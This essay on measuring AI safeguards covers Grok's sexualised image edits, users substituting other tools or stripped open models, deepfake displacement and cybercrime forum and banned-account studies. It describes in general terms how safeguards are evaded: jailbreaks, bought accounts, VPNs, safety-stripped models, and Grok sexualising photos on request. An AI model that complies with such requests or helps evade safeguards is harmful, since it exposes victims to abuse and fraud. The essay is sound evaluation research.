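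Other companies' image tools avoid some of these problems but offer little to compare. In Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine reporters asked the Grok chatbot to sexualise photos of themselves and one another. It did so in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all of the same or nearly the same requests. This is good evidence that the request effect of the companies' safeguards differed greatly. But if a rival tool had almost no such misuse before January, it can't show how quickly the misuse would have faded on a permissive one. The rivals also had no account that posted everything in public, so nobody knows how much people misused them.

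In Reuters' second round, the success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few requests, the true change could be anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 32-point fall. The result therefore does not show that xAI had tightened the chatbot's restrictions. Reuters said it could not tell whether the cause was a new model, a new policy or randomness.

Dedicated deepfake websites could help detect people who moved to them from Grok. Oh found that five leading sites averaged 79 new images an hour while Grok made 6,700, so the sites' output would have risen noticeably if even a small share of Grok's users had moved there. For the same reason, the sites would be a poor untreated comparison group.

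The best available comparison group is probably Grok's other images on X, which had the same audience, paywall and publicity, and which outsiders could count. A study could improve on the simple ratio by using images from the same fad that the new rules did not cover, such as edits that made people look ridiculous without sexualising them. CIR found many such requests, especially about men. If those edits continued while the sexualised ones disappeared, fading attention would be a poor explanation for the drop.

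### Lessons for platforms

CIR drew five lessons from the episode, some better supported than others. It recommended that platforms block common abusive phrases, hold repeat offenders to account, put safeguards on every way of reaching a tool and respond quickly to new workarounds. It also argued that the law should recognise this kind of image editing as abuse.

CIR based the advice about phrases on finding that over half the requests it collected used similar or repeated language. Filtering those phrases would probably have stopped many casual users, but the keyword search may have exaggerated the repetition, and CIR didn't test such a filter. Fontana and colleagues found that the harm often came from combining a photo, a reference image and an innocent-looking instruction, which a list of phrases would miss.

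The evidence for acting against repeat offenders is stronger. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 170 people with at least two confirmed cases accounted for 56 percent of the total. The nine most active averaged 34 cases each, even though the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies. X had limited the feature to paying users by then, so it should have had billing details that made most of these people easier to identify. It apparently didn't use those details to stop some of the most active offenders.

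The continued misuse of Grok's website supports CIR's point about protecting every route. There was less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image tool, which CIR took as a sign that even basic safeguards work. That may be true, but people mostly use those tools in private, where abuse would be less visible anyway.

### The combined effect and the part played by training

The restrictions together very probably caused a large fall in the public misuse of Grok's account. The paywall's effect is the easiest to establish, because unverified users had made 78 percent of the images and made almost none afterwards. Even if demand fell, the paywall must have blocked much of what remained, except where people subscribed to continue. The direct tests of Grok's answers show that its behaviour on X also changed. Fading attention may still account for part of the fall, so the published data don't support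 a precise percentage for the restrictions' effect.

The net effect could be much smaller, because people could still use the website, the app and the free editing tools elsewhere on X, and nobody counted their use before and after. Public posting adds to the harm, so moving the same image to a private app could reduce harm without reducing the number of images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October, so researchers who had kept sampling might have had another change to study.

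None of this measures the effect of safety training. The paywall limited access, and X did not explain whether its "technological measures" included retraining the model, filtering requests or changing Grok's instructions. Bouchaud told WIRED that Grok's website could generate nudity in ways that Grok on X could not, which suggests that much of the change was made outside the model's weights. If both used the same image model, their safety training was identical, and the difference must have come from the system around the model, such as its filters or instructions.

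The Reuters tests also don't let outsiders determine why Grok failed to comply with some requests. Sometimes the chatbot gave no response, showed a generic error or produced a picture of someone else, and it described a request as inappropriate only seven times. A filter could have caused the errors, and training could have caused the refusals.

xAI could separate them by running a random sample of December's requests through the old and new models, first with every filter off and then with the filters on. The difference between the two models' outputs with the filters off would be the request effect of any new training. The company could do this internally, without publishing any images.

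Even a precise estimate would apply mainly to careless misuse of a product that started with very little protection. AI Forensics notes that users had not needed to circumvent anything, because simple requests worked. Basic restrictions can stop many such users, but a similar change might achieve much less in a well-protected model or against people willing to spend hours on a jailbreak.

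## Where refused users go

When a product refuses a harmful request, the user can try another product. This substitution makes a safeguard's net effect smaller than its product effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the safeguard stopped 400 people, but 120 of them succeeded with another tool, so total misuse fell by only 280. Substitution can also invalidate a study's comparison, because refused users often move to the same product that researchers would choose for comparison.

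### How movers spoil a comparison

Suppose all 120 people succeed with the same rival chatbot, and researchers use that chatbot as the comparison. Misuse falls by 400 in the first product and rises by 120 in the second, so difference-in-differences gives

−400 − 120 = −520.

The true reduction is 280. Researchers who assume parallel trends would mistake the rise of 120 for a general increase in misuse and credit the safeguard with preventing the same increase in the first product.

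If D is the fall in the first product and r is the share of it that reappears in the comparison product, then

estimate = −D × (1 + r)

net effect = −D × (1 − r).

Here r is 0.3, so the estimate is almost twice the net effect. If r were 0.5, the estimate would be three times the net effect. If all 400 cases reappeared, the safeguard would have prevented none, but the researchers would report that it had prevented 800.

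A synthetic control reduces this error if the rival makes up only part of the mix. With a weight of 25 percent on the rival, the estimate is −400 − 0.25 × 120 = −430, which is close to the product effect of −400 but still far from the net effect. Removing the movers from the comparison group improves the estimate of the product effect, but researchers still need to measure the movers' misuse elsewhere.

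### Counting every route

The most direct remedy is to add up misuse across all products and tools, so that a case moving from one to another doesn't change the total. But nobody can observe all of them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the full download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. They note that few sources show how much people use open models, and few of those are reliable. They consider downloads the best measure available, but they had to clean the data. They counted only one download per user per day, and for many analyses they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps loading old models that hardly anyone uses.

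Download counts don't show what people do with a model, so researchers do better to count harms, such as frauds or break-ins, regardless of which tool the offender used.

The drawback is that the effect of one safeguard is small compared with all misuse. Suppose there are 10,000 cases a month by all routes. A fall of 280 is then 2.8 percent, and chance alone could change the difference between two months by about 275 in either direction. With a year of data on each side, the expected fall is 3,360 and the margin of error is about 950. The effect would then be clear if nothing else changed, but other things nearly always change over two years.

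### Comparisons that users can't move to

Researchers can also choose a comparison group that refused users are unlikely to join. The earlier comparison between hacking and fraud through the same product meets this condition, because few people blocked from hacking will take up romance fraud instead. This comparison gives the product effect. To estimate the net effect, researchers can compare groups of people, such as the residents of different countries, instead of products, and count all the misuse in each group. Someone who switches chatbots then stays in the same group.

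Some users get around country blocks, however. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for a covert campaign against American data centres. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. If many people do this, a comparison between a blocked country and an open one understates what a fully effective block would achieve. The provider may also record the misuse under the wrong country.

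### Following people after a refusal

A third approach is to find out what refused users did next, as OpenAI did in at least one case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) recounts that the user came back a few weeks later to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on the group's own computers. OpenAI's researchers traced hashtags in the status report to posts on X and two other sites.

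The refusal apparently didn't prevent the campaign. It may have delayed the campaign or made it less effective, but OpenAI couldn't compare it with the version ChatGPT would have helped to plan. The group was also unusually well equipped to find another model, since the user's reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned about the outcome only because the user returned to ChatGPT, which most people who have found a better alternative have no reason to do.

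A provider that tried to trace every refused user would therefore lose track of many of them. Suppose it follows the 400 people in the example, sees 100 give up and 60 succeed elsewhere, and loses track of the other 240. The number who succeed elsewhere is then between 60 and 300, so the net effect is between −340 and −100. This range is wide, but it rules out both full substitution and no substitution. Interviews with former offenders could narrow it.

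Banned files are easier to trace than refused users. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an effort to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. This shows that the models remained available after the ban, but not how many people found them on Hugging Face.

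### OxyContin and heroin

Economists have studied substitution in much more detail with OxyContin, a prescription opioid that releases oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve but worked the same for patients who swallowed it whole. Like safety training, the change was meant to make a product harder to misuse without making it less useful to anyone else.

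The new pills replaced the old ones across the whole United States, so there was no untreated state to serve as a comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how much their residents had misused OxyContin before. The share of people who reported misusing it in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pills mattered, they should have mattered more in Rhode Island. The regression was

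Y(s, t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × Exposure(s) + error,

where Y is the number of deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and Exposure is the state's misuse rate before 2010. The terms α and γ have the same role as in the earlier difference-in-differences regression. The values of δ show how much more deaths changed in the highly exposed states, year by year.

This design avoids the spoiled comparison, at least in the short run, because a person who switches from pills to heroin usually stays in the same state, and the state's total overdose deaths include deaths from both drugs.

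Before 2010, heroin deaths were almost unrelated to OxyContin misuse, with a correlation of 0.019, and the values of δ were close to zero. Afterwards, OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the most exposed quarter of states, and heroin deaths there began to rise faster than elsewhere. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. That amounts to about two more deaths per 100,000 in a state like Rhode Island than in a state like Illinois, compared with an average of about one before the change.

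Other drug policies changed in the same years, so Alpert and colleagues checked whether earlier misuse of painkillers in general also predicted the rise in heroin deaths. It did not, which suggests that the cause was specific to OxyContin. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the rise in heroin deaths largely offset the fall in deaths from other opioids. The estimate of that fall was imprecise, so a moderate net benefit or harm remains possible.

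Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found in monthly data that heroin deaths started to climb in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. They also divided states into four groups by how much oxycodone pharmacies and other buyers had received and how many people had died from heroin, which they used as a proxy for how easy heroin was to get. After the reformulation, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in three of the groups and slightly faster in the fourth, where both measures were high. Among the states with a lot of oxycodone, those where heroin was hard to get did significantly better than those where it was easy.

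Evans and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that a heroin death replaced every opioid death prevented. Their national test could not rule out one-for-one replacement, but that doesn't show it happened, and the results for three of their four groups suggest some benefit.

Heroin deaths could fully offset the fall in OxyContin deaths even if only some users switched, because heroin is more lethal. If it killed four times as large a share of its users, this would happen when only a quarter of those who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment about how they had responded to the new pills. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of these, or about 23 percent of all respondents, had switched to heroin. A count of deaths reflects both how many people switch and how dangerous the alternative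 is, as would a count of AI-enabled crimes.

The substitution also took more than one step. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that some users first moved to a similar prescription opioid. About 18 months later, its maker changed that drug too, and another wave of users then turned to heroin. Earlier studies had attributed that wave to the OxyContin change alone. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) also argues that the result depends on how researchers define the market and its substitutes. If they leave out an important alternative, they can misjudge both where people went and which change caused the move.

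The results looked worse over a longer period. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the data to 2017. The more exposed states had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, and their total overdose rate rose too. This happened even though Powell and Pacula had reason to expect that fewer people would start misusing OxyContin and that deaths would eventually fall. They argue that the new customers helped illegal drug markets grow and develop new products. However, a longer period also gives other factors more time to affect these states differently.

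The numbers don't transfer to AI. Many people who misused OxyContin were addicted, while a person whose request for a phishing email is refused can give up. Fentanyl was far more dangerous than the drug it replaced, whereas a model stripped of its safety training is often less capable than the closed model that refused.

The same design can be applied to AI models. If a developer tightened a filter against fraud, researchers could compare groups of offenders by how heavily they had relied on that product, and count all fraud by each group. Suppose half of the fraudsters in one group of language communities had used the product, but only a tenth in another. If fraud then rises by 6 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, the filter has reduced fraud by about 4 percent for a 40-point difference in reliance. This estimate already includes fraud by people who switched to other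 tools. Researchers would need the earlier usage figures from the developer. They would also need to group the frauds by where the offenders were, which victims' complaints often don't show.

### A deepfake law and a closed site

The most relevant study of displacement in AI misuse concerns deepfake pornography, meaning fake sexual images of real people. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them on request. On May 5, one of the largest deepfake sites closed, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the law caused the closure.

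Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and examined what happened on three other forums: two large sex forums, which they call Website A and Website B, and 4chan, an anonymous message board. They collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025. For each category where people share or request deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from the same forum's other sexual content, such as amateur photos or cartoons, and compared the two over the 23 weeks after the vote.

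| Forum and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Placebo p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
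| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The p-values come from placebo tests like those described earlier. For each category, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro calculated

ratio = average squared gap after the shock / average squared gap before it,

and compared it with the same ratio for the forum's other categories. On Website A, the deepfake category had the largest ratio of 27, so p is 1/27, or 0.037. The 4chan board also came first, but among only ten categories, so its p-value could not have been lower than 0.1. That makes it the weakest of the positive results statistically, although it is by far the largest in number of posts.

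On two of the forums, the gaps are large compared with normal activity. Over the 23 weeks, they add up to about 23 percent of all deepfake posts on Website A during the study, 15 percent of posts on the 4chan board and 5 percent of "AI-generated" posts on Website B. The 4chan posts include replies, but in a random sample of 1,000 thread-opening posts, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images. Most of these requests seemed to be about private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

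On Website A, posts began to rise above the control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and seven weeks before the site closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore moved the start of the shock back to March 16, the date by which websites had to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap changed little, to 763 posts and 103 contributors a week, and the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635, so the result doesn't depend on the exact starting date. They suggest that the early increase came from users anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, but acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

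### Displaced users or better tools?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved deepfake activity to other sites. Activity had moved this way before. The site that closed in 2025 had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

But the closed site seems too small to explain the gaps. In an earlier count, it had 48,734 posts with images or videos from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or about 134 posts a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that. Website A also gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected over the 23 weeks, which is more than had ever posted on the closed site. The closed site may have been busier towards the end, and some people who had only watched there may have started to post or make requests elsewhere. Even so, contributors who moved could account for most of the increase only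 if they became far more active afterwards.

Deepfake posting might also have risen anyway because the tools were improving. The synthetic controls can't rule this out because they are made of content that people mostly produce without AI. They account for growth in a forum's overall popularity, but not for the effect of better image generators.

The supply of tools provides some evidence of such a trend. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted add-on models for image generators on Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, add-ons that depict real people made up 8.5 percent of downloads for an older family of generators and 21 percent for a newer one. The two families may attract different users, but the figures are consistent with demand for deepfakes growing as the generators improved. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that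 sexual content made up a growing share of the paid requests on Civitai. This is weaker evidence because the trend covers all kinds of sexual content, and only 24 of the 321 requests for deepfakes were explicit.

The results from Website B partly fit the tools explanation too. If people had moved there from a deepfake site, posts under "Fakes" and "Celebrities" should have increased, but neither category rose significantly. The increase was in "AI-generated", which also covers invented people. This evidence isn't decisive, because users may have avoided the other two labels for sounding illegal, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out. The timing is also mixed. Posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply, but the number of newly active contributors seems to have risen right after the shock, as displacement would predict.

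The timing on 4chan fits displacement better, since requests overtook the control soon after the vote. But 4chan was offline from April 14 to April 25, which makes the weeks around the vote hard to interpret. Civitai then banned content depicting real people in May, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes as a response to payment companies and new laws. People who could no longer find a model of a particular person there may have asked strangers on 4chan to make the images. That would also be displacement, but from a source of tools rather than from the closed site.

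A better comparison group would be AI-generated sexual images of invented adults. Better tools would increase these as well, while the law and the closure should hardly affect them. If deepfakes of real people began rising faster than these images in early May, displacement would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could also check whether the new contributors had used the same names on the closed site.

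The study is good evidence that the shock didn't reduce deepfake posting on these three forums, but much weaker evidence that the shock increased it. The law may also have had little effect there, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the forums were removing images because of it.

The shock was also a legal one to an image-sharing platform, not a model starting to refuse requests. People who lose a place to post still have the tool and their finished images and only have to find another audience, while people whose image generator refuses have to find another generator and perhaps learn to run it. The share who move could therefore be quite different.

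### The supply of stripped models

Stripped models are an obvious alternative for people whom a closed text model has refused. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many small enough to run on home computers, so deleting an original doesn't remove the model from circulation. But three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, so a hosting site could affect much of the future supply by acting against a few users.

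The number of new originals rose from about 89 to about 338 a month after November 2025, but growth in the applications that use them had already picked up in mid-2025, as the models became easier to install. New applications went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. If a lack of stripped models had been holding misusers back, the faster growth should have come after the jump in supply. Apparently, people can find a stripped model without much trouble but are limited by how easily they can use it.

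The evidence for this is thin, because the data end about four months after the supply jumped, and developers may need longer to build something new. The count of applications also doesn't show how many people use them. An AI model classified 25 percent of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The data don't cover private projects or other hosting sites.

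### When substitution is likely to be large

The drug studies suggest that substitution depends heavily on how easily people can get the alternative. For AI, access to a useful alternative varies more by kind of misuse than by place, since anyone with an internet connection can download a model stripped of its safety training. A small model on a laptop can write a convincing scam message, so a refusal probably prevents few scams by people who know that such models exist. For advanced hacking, the models that people can run themselves may not be good enough, which would leave a refused user without an equally useful alternative. This lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities, so a safeguard's net effect can shrink over time even if it works as well as before.

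Substitution should be smallest for impulsive misuse. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress someone only had to type a reply under a photo, and some would probably not have bothered to look for a separate tool. Organised groups should be the most likely to switch tools, as the campaign against Japan's prime minister suggests.

A safeguard can therefore keep most of its effect on the number of cases but lose most of its effect on harm. Suppose that 360 of the 400 people it stops are casual users and 40 are determined offenders, and that 6 percent of the casual users and 81 percent of the determined offenders succeed elsewhere. About 346 cases stay prevented, or 87 percent of the product effect. But if each determined offender does 100 times as much harm as a casual user, only about 25 percent of the harm stays prevented.

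Substitution also shrinks when several developers act together, as the earlier example of two products showed. But some users may still move to a more dangerous alternative, as they did in the second wave of heroin use after another drug maker closed off the nearest one. In AI, users might similarly move from closed models, where a provider can at least watch for misuse, to stripped models that nobody monitors. Common standards for closed models would probably still reduce misuse by people who don't know how to run a model themselves, but researchers who counted only misuse of closed models would overstate the benefit.

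## What the evidence on cybercrime shows

Two large datasets show how criminals use AI for hacking and online fraud, and they seem to conflict. In the study of underground forums discussed earlier, Hughes, Collier and Thomas found little sign that AI was making cybercrime easier for beginners. Anthropic's investigators found hundreds of people using Claude to write malware, and rated a growing share of them as dangerous. People cite the forum study as evidence that safeguards work, so it matters whether the two datasets conflict.

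### Talk on the forums

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and December 10, 2025. Two researchers then analysed about 3,200 of these threads by hand: 300 drawn at random, another 300 drawn from across the topics discussed, and 2,603 selected by a small language model.

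The forum members mostly used AI for schemes that make a little money from each of many attempts, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud. Beginners who wanted to hack found the ready-made scripts already on the forums more useful than AI coding tools. Experienced programmers saved some time on ordinary coding. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software vulnerability.

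They also followed what members wrote about guardrails, their word for refusals and similar restrictions. At first, members shared jailbreaks that worked on the mainstream chatbots. After late 2024, many complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to slower, weaker offline models. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add friction for beginners, but they don't think guardrails can deter motivated attackers. The University of Edinburgh's press statement about the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, makes the stronger claim that guardrails had "significant effects in reducing harm". The posts are good evidence that guardrails add friction, but nobody measured how much harm they prevented.

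The small language model sorted all 97,895 threads in the study and labelled 97.3 percent of them "other". Threads with that label could still be about criminal use of AI, because the four alternative labels all concerned "vibe coding" or "vibe hacking", in which someone describes a task in ordinary language and leaves the code to the AI. A thread about writing romance scams with ChatGPT would belong under "other", and so would one that matched the search only because it mentioned a phone model.

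The sorting was also unreliable. When the researchers read the threads that the model had picked out, about a fifth were irrelevant, and the model had nearly always chosen the wrong one of the four labels. They don't report how many relevant threads it missed. If 5 percent of the "other" threads concerned criminal use of AI, that would be about 4,800 threads, more than twice the roughly 2,100 relevant ones that the model found. The random sample is better evidence because it revealed common uses of AI that didn't appear among the threads the model had selected.

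### Anthropic's banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts and found that 560 (67.3 percent) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between machines in a network they had broken into. Four fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs on a user's computer.

The 67.3 percent is a share of accounts that Anthropic had already banned for malicious hacking. The investigators included only those with enough detail to classify. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of cybercriminals, or of Claude's users, use AI to write malware.

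The rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, from 33 percent to 56 percent, also needs careful interpretation. Each account's score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of separate scores for the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these scores instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still rank high. The total measures how worrying an account looked, and they warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. They report that a majority of accounts in the second half of the year were rated medium, so at most about 6 percent can have been rated higher.

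Anthropic's September report describes what some users achieved:

- A lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14 of them. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.
- A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.
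- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. It found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.
- An operator whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". The cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Both undergraduates were studying computer engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. The hacktivist may have been less skilled, but Anthropic describes no earlier attacks to show what this person could do without AI. The cases are better evidence that one person can now do the work of a team.

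None of the attackers depended on an entirely new technique. Verizon, which analysed most of the same Anthropic data for its annual report on data breaches, reached a similar conclusion. According to theCUBE Research, fewer than 2.5 percent of its observations involved less common techniques with few earlier malware examples. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that attackers mostly use AI to work faster. The gain in speed can be large, as the paper also mentions the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely, in July 2026.

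### How both can be right

Much of the apparent conflict arises because people can use AI without benefiting from it. A beginner who asks Claude for malware and gets a program that doesn't work could be one of the 560 accounts and also complain on a forum that AI is useless. Anthropic recorded what people tried to do with Claude, while the forum researchers looked for signs that AI had changed cybercriminals' business.

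The two groups of people also differ. Anyone can join the forums, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out state hackers and organised crime, both of which appear in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic's investigators see only the people they caught misusing Claude, so they have no record of those who gave up on AI or never tried it.

Suppose that 100,000 people commit cybercrime and 1,000 of them use a model very effectively. A provider that caught 80 percent of these effective users would have 800 alarming cases. A researcher who read 300 random forum threads, each by a different person, would expect to find only three of them. If the effective users post half as often as everyone else, the researcher would have about a one in five chance of finding none. The provider and the researcher could both describe what they saw accurately and still give their readers opposite impressions.

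Successful criminals have reasons to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were profitable for them, someone would be selling tools or guides for it on the forums, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is fair for beginners, who depend on such products, but weaker for skilled users. Anthropic found several groups working with attack software that anyone can download, so there may be little left to sell. Someone who knows how to direct a general-purpose model also needs access to it more than a special criminal version. The forums do have a lively trade in chatbot accounts, and Anthropic describes brokers who resell stolen access keys.

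Timing is only a limited explanation for the difference between the two studies' findings, because about nine of the twelve months in the analysis of banned accounts fall within the period of the original forum study. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 10, 2026 and read a sample of 575 more threads. They found that AI coding had spread widely in the underground since the start of the year, but that only people who already had skills were using it effectively.

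The two sources disagree on this point. Guru and colleagues report that more low-skilled and mid-skilled users were using the model for live operations, and that a user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. But a beginner can get a high score by attempting something serious and failing. To settle the question, Anthropic could take a random sample of the accounts it considers unskilled and check with the intended victims whether the attacks worked.

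### From friction to an effect of safety training

In *Cybercriminals gave AI a go*, a Euronews article about the forum study, Desmarais infers that AI companies' guardrails are working "so far". There are at least three other reasons why AI might have done little for the people on these forums.

The models may have been of little use to beginners anyway. If refusals were the main obstacle, models that don't refuse should have helped, and such models were on sale. Until late 2024, sellers on most major forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that it ran on a freely available model with six billion weights. Uncensored models also seem to have been a small part of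 forum trade, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified only 32 listings involving them among 16,106 from three forums.

Opinions from when jailbreaks still worked support the same conclusion. The security company Sophos looked at several cybercrime forums in November 2023 and again a year later, and its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reports that many members were sceptical of AI both times. Most of that period came before the complaints about failing jailbreaks, so refusals can't be the main reason for the scepticism.

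This is good evidence that refusals prevented little hacking by beginners in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2026, because a model with six billion weights is a poor guide to what a current model would do without safeguards. The cases in Anthropic's September report suggest that the best models can now do much of an attacker's work, so a refusal can deny an attacker more help than it could when most of the forum posts were written.

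Bans and monitoring may also have caused much of the friction. Forum members asked for help getting around bans and bought accounts from one another, which they would hardly have done if bans didn't hinder them. Jailbreaks usually stopped working within days on the mainstream chatbots, but old ones kept working on downloaded models because nobody could update the copies. Both kinds of model had safety training, so this difference suggests that much of the protection came from providers continuing to monitor use and make changes, whether through filters, bans or further training. Some of the difference may also come from weaker training in the open models, since members described DeepSeek as less restricted than its American competitors.

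Capable users may not need to make forbidden requests. The experienced programmers on the forums used chatbots to fix errors and write routine code, and safety training couldn't make a model refuse those requests without also making it refuse millions of legitimate ones. Many of the accounts Anthropic banned did make openly malicious requests, and some got a great deal of help. Safety training evidently didn't stop these users, but Anthropic hasn't published how many similar requests Claude refused, so nobody can calculate the request effect from the banned accounts.

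The forum study therefore supports only the claim that, by 2025, the safeguards on mainstream chatbots, taken together, were making it harder for beginners to get forbidden help. It does not estimate how many crimes that prevented, and beginners probably cause less harm per person than the groups in Anthropic's report.

The study's best evidence for guardrails concerns harassment rather than hacking. In 2023, a forum member sold AI-made nude pictures of any woman a customer chose, at $1 for one or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues argue that the popularity of such services indicates that guardrails kept most people from making the pictures themselves. Grok's surge in January 2026 fits this argument well. Safety training and filters probably matter most when the model's output is itself the harmful product and the user lacks the skills to make it another way.

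### A natural experiment with forum posts

CrimeBB could support a better test. Academics can access it under a licence agreement, and Hughes and colleagues have already counted the threads that mention Claude, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and other products over time. Researchers could check how discussion of each model changed after its developer altered the safeguards on a known date, such as the launch of GPT-5 or the return of Fable 5. Anthropic now blocks requests for ransomware and mass data theft as they arrive on its most capable models, but this change is harder to use because Guru and colleagues don't say when it began.

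The total number of threads about a model would be a poor outcome measure, because a stricter filter might increase it by prompting more complaints. Researchers should separately count threads in which someone describes getting usable help with a crime and threads in which someone complains of being refused. If reports of success fall and complaints rise, the safeguard is the likely cause. If both fall, people may simply have lost interest in the model. People should label the threads, or at least check a large sample of the labels, without seeing the date or the model's name.

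For the successes, a difference-in-differences regression would be

log(expected threads) = α(m) + γ(t) + β × After(m, t),

where the terms have the same roles as in the earlier regressions, with models as the units and months as the periods. A β of −0.36 would mean 30 percent fewer reports of success. The term γ(t), for changes that affect every model, matters a lot here. The extended forum data contain about 11,000 matching threads a month since December 2025, compared with about 2,600 a month before, so if the method of collection stayed the same, talk about AI has roughly quadrupled.

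Relevant threads are much rarer. Of the topics into which the researchers' software sorted the threads, 11 were about AI, and none of these had more than 100 threads in any month until the end of 2025. If a model had 20 reports of success a month, or 60 in three months, and a new safeguard reduced them to 42 over the next three months, the fall of 18 would have a margin of error of about 20, so it could be chance. If five developers made similar changes at different times, the total would fall by 90, from 300 to 210, with a margin of error of about 44, and the effect would be clear.

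Downloaded models have safety training that never changes, but using them as a comparison group would exaggerate the effect because refused users often move to them, as in the earlier example of the rival chatbot. These models would be better suited to studying substitution. Forum members tend to keep the same username, so researchers could find everyone who complained of a refusal and read their posts from the next three months without identifying them.

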